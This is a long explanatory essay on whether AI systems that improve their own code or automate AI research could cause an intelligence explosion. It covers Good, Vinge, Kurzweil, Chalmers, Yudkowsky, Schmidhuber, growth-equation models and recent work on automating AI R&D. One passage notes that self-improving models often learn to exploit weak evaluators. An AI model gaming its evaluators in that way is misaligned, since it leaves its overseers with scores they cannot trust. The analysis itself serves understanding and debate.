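# Could an AI System That Keeps Improving Its Own Code Cause an Intelligence Explosion?

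## What "singularity" and "self-improvement" can mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the work of improving AI, each improved system does that work better than the last, and progress accelerates until the systems far exceed human ability. The loop behind it, in which each improved system makes the next improvement, is called recursive self-improvement. "Singularity" is a much looser term that writers have used for several claims about runaway technological change. One of the best known, Ray Kurzweil's, does not depend on a machine that improves itself.

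The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long, and a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Much of the debate since 1965 has been about a few sentences in a paper Good published on the subject that year.

### Good's argument

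Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

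The first three steps are close to true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) explained why the process would repeat. If people designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

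The fourth step, that an intelligence explosion follows, requires more than continued improvement, because improvement can continue without going far or fast. Suppose that one generation gains 10% over its predecessor, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, a pattern Chalmers raises as a way for the argument to fail. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every generation gains 10% instead, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, which takes 49 years at one generation a year and seven weeks at one a day. The first three steps don't determine which of these cases would occur, so they don't justify Good's word "unquestionably". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the sentence containing that word, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas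 become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

Good also starts the loop with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, and he thought that building it would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. We can therefore learn little from his argument about a system that writes excellent code but has poor judgement about which experiment to run. Chalmers notes that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level, if it can improve itself or design something better. He leaves this possibility open but doesn't rely on it, because he says humanity is the only clear case of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way.

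The word "self" is also ambiguous. Good wrote about machines that design other machines. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe his proposal as machines "smart enough to make themselves smarter". That phrase could mean a single program that rewrites its own files, a system that designs a successor which must then be trained from scratch, or a whole industry whose AI systems shorten the time to the next ones. Good's reasoning applies equally to all three, but evidence about one is harder to apply to the others. For example, if a program stops improving after a few rewrites of its own files, that is only weak evidence that an industry would stop improving too.

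### What there is to change in an AI system

Most AI systems today consist of a neural network and some ordinary software around it. The network takes in numbers that represent the input, such as a sentence or an image. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats this over many layers to produce an answer. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more, which hold most of what a model has learned.

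Training, not a person, sets a network's weights, usually by a method called gradient descent. A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how it works. Suppose the network's answer is w times the input, the input is 2, and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the network answers 2. The error is 4, and its square, 16, is the loss, which training is meant to lower. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is −16, so raising w lowers the loss, and gradient descent raises w slightly. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the answer rises to 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. After many steps w settles near 3, which gives the right answer.

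With a billion weights, the hard part is finding out which way to move each one. Backpropagation works this out for all of them in one backward sweep, whereas nudging each weight separately and checking whether the loss fell would take a billion runs of the network. The sweep starts at the output by calculating how the loss depends on the last layer's results. It then works back one layer at a time, multiplying at each layer by how strongly that layer's results respond to its inputs (the chain rule of calculus). This takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for one ordinary run. Gradient descent then uses the gradient that backpropagation has computed to change the weights. Together, the two methods make up a learning rule, a fixed recipe for turning errors into changes.

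Ordinary training makes a network better at its task, but it isn't recursive, because the training procedure stays as the engineers wrote it. The learner doing its task is the inner loop. A process that changes the training procedure, the network's architecture, or the software around it is an outer loop. Improvement becomes recursive when the system that improves in the inner loop also makes the changes in the outer loop.

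An outer loop can act on six different parts of a system, and the waiting time differs a great deal between them.

| Part | What it is | What has to happen before a change pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | More training, or direct edits with effects that are hard to foresee |
| Harness | The ordinary code around the model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search | Almost nothing: the next run uses the new code |
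| Training code | The program that lays out the network and runs the training | A new training run |
| Learning rule | The recipe that turns errors into weight changes | Trial runs on small networks, then a new training run |
| Data | The examples, tasks and scores that the network trains on | Collecting or generating the data, then training |
| Hardware | The chips that do the arithmetic | New chip designs and sometimes new factories |

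Of these, the harness, the training code and the learning rule are code in the everyday sense. The weights are instead a huge table of numbers that no one can read and edit the way a programmer edits a program. A system that rewrites its harness can benefit within minutes, but its weights don't change. If it rewrites training code, the benefit goes to a successor, and someone has to pay for the computing power to train that successor. The idea of a program that gets smarter with each edit to its own code fits the harness best, but the harness holds the smallest part of what a modern system has learned.

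The waiting times set the speed of the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, since each turn of the loop ends with a newly trained model, and chip production has the longest, since a turn may end with a new factory. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion a "software" one if software improvements alone are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. If they are not enough, progress might still accelerate once chip technology also improves or, failing that, once chip production also grows. Cunningham and colleagues add human researchers and the computing power they use for experiments, which are inputs to the loop but not parts of the system. A shortage of either can stall the loop even when the software is improving quickly.

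### The several meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, though he seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence in 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made it famous. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

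Vinge's singularity is mainly a limit of prediction, a point past which "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers were already feeling this limit, because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not write about. His picture also includes a feedback loop, since he saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, but the limit of prediction would remain even if they never did. He also warned against confusing a mind's speed with its depth. A dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand subjective years would probably never arrive at a human insight.

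It is hard to know what evidence could count for or against a claim that the future is unpredictable. Vinge's description of what he would expect to see if no singularity came is easier to check against evidence. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work for each new generation, so the loop in which machines design better machines would not close. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up" and the runaway would never start.

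Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, means something else. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that evolution, including the evolution of technology, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its pace grows exponentially. In his account, when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing power. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total can be reconstructed by counting the first decade at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth, which gives 20,460 years. The doubling is an extrapolation that depends on judgements about how to count progress in things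 as different as cells, wheels and web pages.

The acceleration Kurzweil describes began with life on Earth, so it cannot depend on AI that improves AI, although he does expect enhanced minds to continue it. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expects growth before the middle of the century to be so steep that it looks vertical, but says the growth rates "will still be finite". He also rejects Vinge's limit of prediction, because he thinks people can reason abstractly about minds greater than their own.

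Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), distinguishes three views: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). Each has a modest core claim and a strong one. He thought the core claims support one another: technological change speeds up further change, minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claims conflict. Extending today's smooth curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that such a future can't be forecast. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after minds running at the speed of transistors take over the work, which contradicts the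 strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

Yudkowsky makes that last view specific in a post for MIRI, where he compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The comparison is good because a chain reaction has a threshold. If each improvement sets off 0.9 others, a hundred improvements lead to about 900 more before the process dies out. If each sets off 1.1, the process keeps growing until something else stops it. How quickly it grows is a separate question that depends on how long one improvement takes to produce the next.

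People still use the word "singularity" loosely in public. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way and that it was part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. This is close to Kurzweil's meaning and leaves open whether Good's loop is running.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for Good's loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His version of the argument uses defined terms. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human being. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human being as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

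1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include war, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the last two steps, but his argument does not require it. A reader can therefore accept every premise as he states it and still doubt that anything explosive will happen within a few years.

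He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, but copying a brain doesn't, because a more faithful copy of the same brain is no more intelligent.

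The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G be any capacity that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can create in another. Suppose that people can create a system with 10% more G than they have, and that any increase in G raises G′ by at least the same factor. Then the new system can create one with at least 10% more G than its own, and so on. The thesis only has to hold for 49 such steps for G to become a hundred times as large.

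Stated this way, the argument also allows for an uninteresting explosion, in which a system keeps using its programming ability to become a better programmer but hardly improves at science or anything else people care about. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough abilities rise together to make an explosion interesting, but concedes that the question is open.

Chalmers offers little support for the proportionality thesis itself. His main example is that Turing, whose ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, and a comparison between two people cannot establish how returns behave over dozens of generations. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious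 structural obstacle, but he thinks the most likely obstacles overall are motivational, meaning that people or machines may decide not to go on.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, though its definition of AI++ relies on the distance in intelligence between a human and a mouse, which no one can measure. Prinz (2013) found several faults in the reasoning, the most serious being that human life may end before there is a singularity. Chalmers would count that as a defeater, something that prevents a singularity, and it is not an objection to the loop itself. In his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers kept to the same idea of a rapid increase to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates more intelligent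 ones.

### Literal infinity and the more modest claim

The subject looks foolish under an uncharitable reading, in which intelligence becomes infinite on a particular date, or one program edits its own code overnight and becomes omnipotent.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that machines that design faster machines would reach a limit point, and Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. If the researchers are machines that speed up with each doubling, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers, who recounts both arguments, points out that the known laws of physics don't permit indefinite doublings. He also notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 article, which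 predicted a singularity by 2021, is now labeled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate or the hardware extrapolation behind it.

The overnight story has some basis in the literature too. Vinge wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and Chalmers mentions people who expect the step from AI+ to AI++ to take days. But even in Yudkowsky's strong claim, the process stops at physical limits, so the notion of omnipotence comes from people who mock the idea. The 2007 post calls their attitude "apocalyptism", the habit of treating the singularity as a religion for nerds without considering its arguments.

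Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, objected that there are limits to how big and fast computers can get, so a self-improving system would only reach the same end point a bit sooner. This rules out infinite growth in intelligence, but whether it rules out a weaker kind of singularity depends on how high the limits are. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical maximum. If that maximum is a thousand times present ability, reaching it "a bit sooner" could itself be the intelligence explosion.

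Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, describes Good's thesis as a process that could continue "to the point of vastly exceeding human intelligence". He sees the main uncertainty as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. With a time limit added, the charitable reading is that a feedback loop carries AI far past human ability within years. This requires neither infinite growth nor a single program that does everything alone. Good and Yudkowsky have both defended something like this claim, and Chalmers has defended a slower version. Serious opponents think that the returns shrink too quickly or that the loop will run short of some input it cannot supply for itself.

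### A ladder of four claims

There are at least two intermediate positions between "AI is useful to AI researchers" and "intelligence goes to infinity," and people on opposite sides of the debate often defend claims of different strengths.

1. AI helps to improve AI.
2. The loop runs without people.
3. Acceleration sustains itself: AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.
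4. Growth diverges in finite time: the formula for progress reaches infinity at a definite date.

The first claim is very weak. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, for example, without setting off runaway growth.

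Headlines about AI building AI usually bring the second claim to mind, and other writers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for it. This claim is about who does the work, not how fast progress is. In a fully automated laboratory, each improvement could still be twice as hard as the last, and progress would then slow down. The third claim could hold while people still do some of the research, because it requires a fixed number of researchers, which need not be zero. A thousand engineers whose tools improve quickly enough might sustain an acceleration that would be impossible without those tools.

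Cunningham and colleagues call the fourth claim an "intelligence explosion", which they define as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This is far narrower than what Good or Chalmers had in mind, so a reader who moves between these authors can easily think they disagree when they do not. The charitable reading requires only an acceleration that lasts long enough to take AI far beyond human ability, and the acceleration may then stop.

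### The growth equation

One equation is enough to separate slow growth from explosive growth:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. Cunningham and colleagues use A for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a system to a given ability takes less computing power. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback, or how much a higher level speeds up the next advance. If A doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 1.4 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1, and 2.8 when p is 1.5. Outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, stay fixed.

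If k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| p | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 1.99 | Time to reach A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 | 1.94 |

The last solution diverges in finite time because its denominator reaches zero at t = 2. For any constant p above 1 and k = 1, the solution diverges at t = 1/(p − 1), which is 10 when p is 1.1 and 100 when p is 1.01. Cunningham and colleagues find the same three regimes in a more general model, where the feedback strength is a sum over several loops. When that sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and above 1 it rises.

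At t = 1, halfway to the divergence, the values in the three columns are still fairly close (2.25, 2.7 and 4). With noisy measurements and an unknown k, it would be hard to tell which equation produced them. Smooth past progress is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, and a period of rapid progress is weak evidence for one. The useful evidence is about p, which describes whether the same effort produces proportionally larger or smaller gains at a higher level of technology.

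Progress continues even when p is below 1. With p = 0.5, A still passes every level eventually, and it does so sooner if k is large. Exponential growth could meet the charitable reading's requirements for distance and speed if k were large enough, but its growth rate never rises and it does not count as self-sustaining acceleration.

In the simple equation the third and fourth rungs of the ladder coincide, because any constant p above 1 sends A to infinity in finite time. They can differ if p changes. Suppose the growth rate is 1 + ln A, which rises without limit but by less and less for each unit increase in A. Then A is about 295 at t = 1.9 and about 595 at t = 2, and it never becomes infinite at any later date. This is the "double" exponential that Kurzweil says he sees in computing, with a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Or suppose that p is 1.5 until A reaches 400 and then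 falls to 0.5, with no sudden change in speed. A is then 1,600 at t = 2 instead of infinite, but it passes 48,000 by t = 2.9 because progress was already very fast when p fell. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback strengths to change as bottlenecks appear, and remark that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

The choice of A also matters. Chalmers observes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. In the equation, replacing A with its logarithm turns the exponential into a straight line, so whether progress counts as accelerating depends on the scale. Taking the logarithm does not remove the singularity, however, because the logarithm of 1/(1 − t/2)² still diverges at t = 2. If A is algorithmic efficiency, an A of 400 means that training to a fixed ability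 takes one four-hundredth of the computing power it once did, not that the system is 400 times as intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues allow that efficiency could accelerate while the systems' abilities do not.

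## The case that repeated small improvements are enough

The growth equation does not depend on the size of any single improvement, so fast growth can come from a few large advances or from many small ones that arrive quickly and build on each other. As an analogy, Yudkowsky points out that an investment that returns 0.1% every hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, if the investor can reinvest the gains. Compounded hourly for a year, 0.1% becomes more than a 6,000-fold gain.

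The view that small improvements are enough for an intelligence explosion depends on four premises:

1. A search procedure can look for better versions of an AI system's code, as it can for any other program.
2. An automatic test can tell better versions from worse ones.
3. Skill gained in one round of improvement helps with the next round.
4. Useful changes do not run out early.

Searching for code changes and checking them with a good test is enough to produce steady improvement. For the improvement to accelerate, each new version of the system must also be better at searching than the last, and there must be enough useful changes left to find.

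These premises could describe either a program that edits itself or a company whose AI systems do the research and development (R&D) behind its next model. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defends the self-editing version. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (Schmidhuber, 2020), an overview of his own work, he says he wants to build "truly self-improving AIs" limited only by computability and physics. Yudkowsky also expects runaway improvement in a single system, though he doesn't rule out a whole economy of AIs that improve one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defend the company version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

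The last two don't claim that every step must be small. Yudkowsky thinks a basic breakthrough by human researchers might start the process, and Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms in AI" among the advances they have in mind. Neither commits to the stronger view that no large step is ever needed.

### Programs that search for better programs

A computer can change a program's code, run the result and score it, even when the program is an AI system. Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), starts from the claim that no small set of algorithms captures what learning is. It argues that a learner should therefore work on both solving each problem and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. A strategy for improving strategies is itself a strategy, so the learner can try to improve that as well.

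In the thesis, Schmidhuber tried this with genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, discards those that score badly, and makes new ones by randomly altering and mixing the rest. He applied the method to itself to evolve better ways of doing genetic programming. According to the abstract, experiments with a small self-extending language produced no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers of the time were too weak to make one likely. Schmidhuber (2017), a set of slides, lists the thesis as the first concrete recursive self-improvement, but that description fits the design better than the results.

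His later designs gave the learner more control over its own learning. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a neural network that can read and change its own weights as it runs. Some of its outputs form an address that selects a connection. Each extra output doubles the number of connections the network can select, so about 20 are enough for a million weights. Gradient descent sets the starting weights, and from then on the network can in principle run any learning rule on itself. The system in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) runs continuously without resets and can change the code it uses to change itself. It can therefore evolve "smart" search strategies to replace random mutation. The system keeps a change only if the evidence suggests that it has collected reward faster since making the change, counting the time it spends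 computing.

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, uses a much stricter test. It rewrites part of its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber says it can't get stuck at a local optimum, because the proof must also show that it would not be better to keep looking for another rewrite. This guarantee helps only where such proofs exist and the machine can find them, and nobody knows how to write one for most changes to a large neural network.

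Most self-improving systems use a weaker evaluator, and their success depends heavily on how good it is. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that systems trained on their own output improve where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and get worse where it can't. It ranks formal proof checkers among the strongest evaluators and a model's opinion of its own work among the weakest. Models often learn to exploit the weak ones. In nearly all the papers, the test is fixed and external, and people audit the outcome. One person classified the papers, mostly by keyword rules, so the counts are approximate.

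For AI research, this evidence only partly supports the premise about testing. A computer can measure a network's loss, running speed or benchmark score within minutes or days. No comparable score exists for whether a research direction deserves a year of work, and Chen and colleagues identify choosing a direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved.

### The argument from evolution

The best evidence that small changes can add up to general intelligence is that they have done so once. Natural selection produced human beings through mutation, recombination and differences in survival, with no foresight and no model of how a brain works. Yudkowsky infers that, in principle, a design process needs to be no more sophisticated than natural selection to reach human-level intelligence.

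He also argues that improvements did not become much harder to find as brains got better. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the next step, to modern humans, took 1.8 million. The intervals are weak evidence on their own because the second step may have been smaller, so he also compares our ancestors with their rivals. If each advance had been far harder to find than the one before, chimpanzees should have acquired a simple protolanguage during the long time our ancestors needed to develop full grammar from theirs.

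His other argument comes from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750. If each new mutation had brought much less benefit than the last, the evolution of the human brain would have almost stopped.

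This argument is about fitness, though, and a gain in fitness need not reflect an equal gain in ability. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone wants the cleverest mate, being slightly more intelligent can lead to having many more offspring. Selection for intelligence could then have remained strong even as the gains in ability shrank.

One objection is that evolution had vast amounts of time and enormous populations. Yudkowsky quotes an estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms lived before humans appeared, and no laboratory can test that many designs. Evolution may also have been lucky. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone asking about it must live on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

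Yudkowsky relies on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to judge how much luck the evolution of human intelligence required. Suppose intelligence requires several steps that would each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen, they will tend to be spaced about evenly through the planet's history, however much they differ in difficulty. The time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short for such a step, so that period probably didn't require extraordinary luck, though the first complex cells may have.

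The reply to the problem of numbers is Chalmers's point that designers have foresight, so they can propose informed changes. An engineer can picture a whole design, foresee a fault and correct it before building anything. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because it's hard to reach one through steps that are each useful, while people use wheels widely. AI systems may have some of this foresight too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

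I think this reply is right that informed designers need far fewer trials, but it also changes what the argument from evolution can support.

If much of the improvement comes from foresight, the success of blind variation no longer shows that small steps are enough with realistic resources. Yudkowsky accepts that blind search alone isn't enough. In 2013, he noted that genetic algorithms could design an interesting radio antenna but were nowhere near designing a spider's brain, even with hundredfold speed-ups.

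He compares search processes by how intelligent they are and how many designs they can try. Natural selection tries an immense number of designs with no intelligence, while human researchers use a lot of intelligence to try a few. A system in between might start an intelligence explosion before it could match a human computer scientist. His median guess was that starting one would take much more than an improved genetic algorithm, but significantly less than many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He says he guessed this mostly because he doesn't know where in that range the threshold lies.

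### Reinvesting the gains

*Homo erectus* could not use its intelligence to redesign its own genes. The fossil record is therefore evidence about how much improvement a roughly constant process of selection can produce, but it has no example of the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs. Yudkowsky adds this feedback in a thought experiment he calls "folding in". Improving intelligence remains as difficult as it was for evolution, but the system's current intelligence determines how fast the design work goes.

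Suppose that ability A equals W^a, where W is the total design work so far. If the rate of work is proportional to A, then A follows the growth equation from the previous section with p = 2 − 1/a.

| Returns on design work | a | p after folding in | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0.5 | 0 | Constant speed |
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| Increasing | 1.5 | 1.33 | Diverges in finite time |

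Yudkowsky leaves his curves informal, but he reads the human record as showing proportional or moderately increasing returns. He also thinks selection on brains probably grew stronger over time, which could explain the apparent increase. In that case, a would be about 1 and folding in would give only exponential growth. That growth could still be extremely fast, because a program can test a change to its code in far less time than a human generation takes.

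He expects a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to start improving rapidly, with intermediate outcomes unlikely. This doesn't follow from the formula, in which even a weak system keeps improving. His prediction also requires the assumption that a system below some level of ability can find hardly any worthwhile changes, much as mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. If that level is close to that of a human computer scientist, people will have to make most of the improvements until AI reaches it.

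Yudkowsky mostly expects one project to pull ahead, because high returns would turn a lead of a few days into an enormous one. He took the alternative more seriously after the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI designs would become similar enough to share improvements. Open-source chess programs had already progressed faster by sharing theirs.

### A company whose AI systems build the next model

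In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, a company's AI systems do research that produces a better model, and copies of that model then do more of the research. No model has to edit itself. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and, as Olson reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

AI systems already do small versions of each task. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists systems that find better optimisation algorithms for training networks, help write the code for new systems, and run experiments to improve them step by step. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see a tool comparable to a modern programming language or a spreadsheet. Some older technologies also contributed to their own improvement,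 but Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could replace people in a growing share of the work, so that each advance speeds up more of the process.

Running many copies of an AI system is a large part of their case. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though the authors say this could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes systems that match human experts at AI research and need no more computing power to run than today's. It also counts each copy as a separate researcher, although the authors note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work.

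Small gains would add up quickly in such a workforce. The paper uses an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Thirty-five improvements of 2% each would produce one doubling, so matching that pace would take slightly less than two improvements a week.

Whether the pace would rise depends on λ, which measures how much progress extra research labour brings, and β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research and the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, then p in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work on three areas of AI research, and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress that takes a year today would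 take about five weeks.

These doublings, like those in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, would reach infinity if they never stopped, in this case after about 19 months. The authors reject that result because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast. They expect diminishing returns to end the acceleration eventually, but don't know how much AI would improve before then.

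They also acknowledge that the estimates are weak. Progress accelerates only if λ divided by β is above 1, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from larger computers.

Other obstacles could slow the loop even if good ideas remain plentiful:

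- **Experiments.** Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that more efficient algorithms could make experiments progressively faster. Chan and colleagues point out that the same algorithms make the largest training runs more efficient too. If useful experiments have to grow in step with those runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.
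- **Tasks that resist automation.** Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that fast enough automation can overcome such tasks. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere make growth diverge within six years. The model includes hardware and the wider economy, so it is only indirect support for a loop that runs on software alone.
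- **Waiting time.** Training runs can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model between runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but that productivity gains so far are too small to start one.

The paper's most specific date is mid-2028, when "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to automate research projects lasting months. The date rests on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system completes about half the time. This horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The 21 months from September 2026 to mid-2028 allow seven doublings at the recent pace, which would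 lengthen a one-day task to 128 working days, or about six months. The older pace would allow three doublings, for a task of only eight days. Even if the faster trend holds, the date is for automating long projects, while the 17-month calculation starts only when AI does all of the research, for which the paper gives no date.

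## The case that a qualitative leap is needed

If improvements to AI are interchangeable, enough small gains are worth as much as one large one. People who think an intelligence explosion needs a qualitative leap reject this. They expect small, separately tested changes to run out at some level, however quickly an AI system makes them, unless an advance of another kind comes first. They disagree about what that advance is, and debates often run three claims together:

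1. New ideas: most progress comes from a few rare ideas, such as a new kind of network, and tuning an existing design does not lead to them.
2. A threshold of understanding: a system must understand its own design in general terms before it can improve it much. Below that level, self-editing fizzles out.
3. The wrong kind of system: present methods, above all language models, lack something basic that no amount of refinement will add.

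Only the last of these claims is made mainly by sceptics. Yudkowsky, for example, expects an explosion once a system passes the threshold. If today's self-editing programs stall, that counts against the view that small improvements are enough, but he would expect systems below the threshold to stall.

### Language models as the wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of a text. LeCun argues that text contains too little of what people and animals learn from seeing and acting. In 2022 he proposed building systems around a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms. A system could then plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them.

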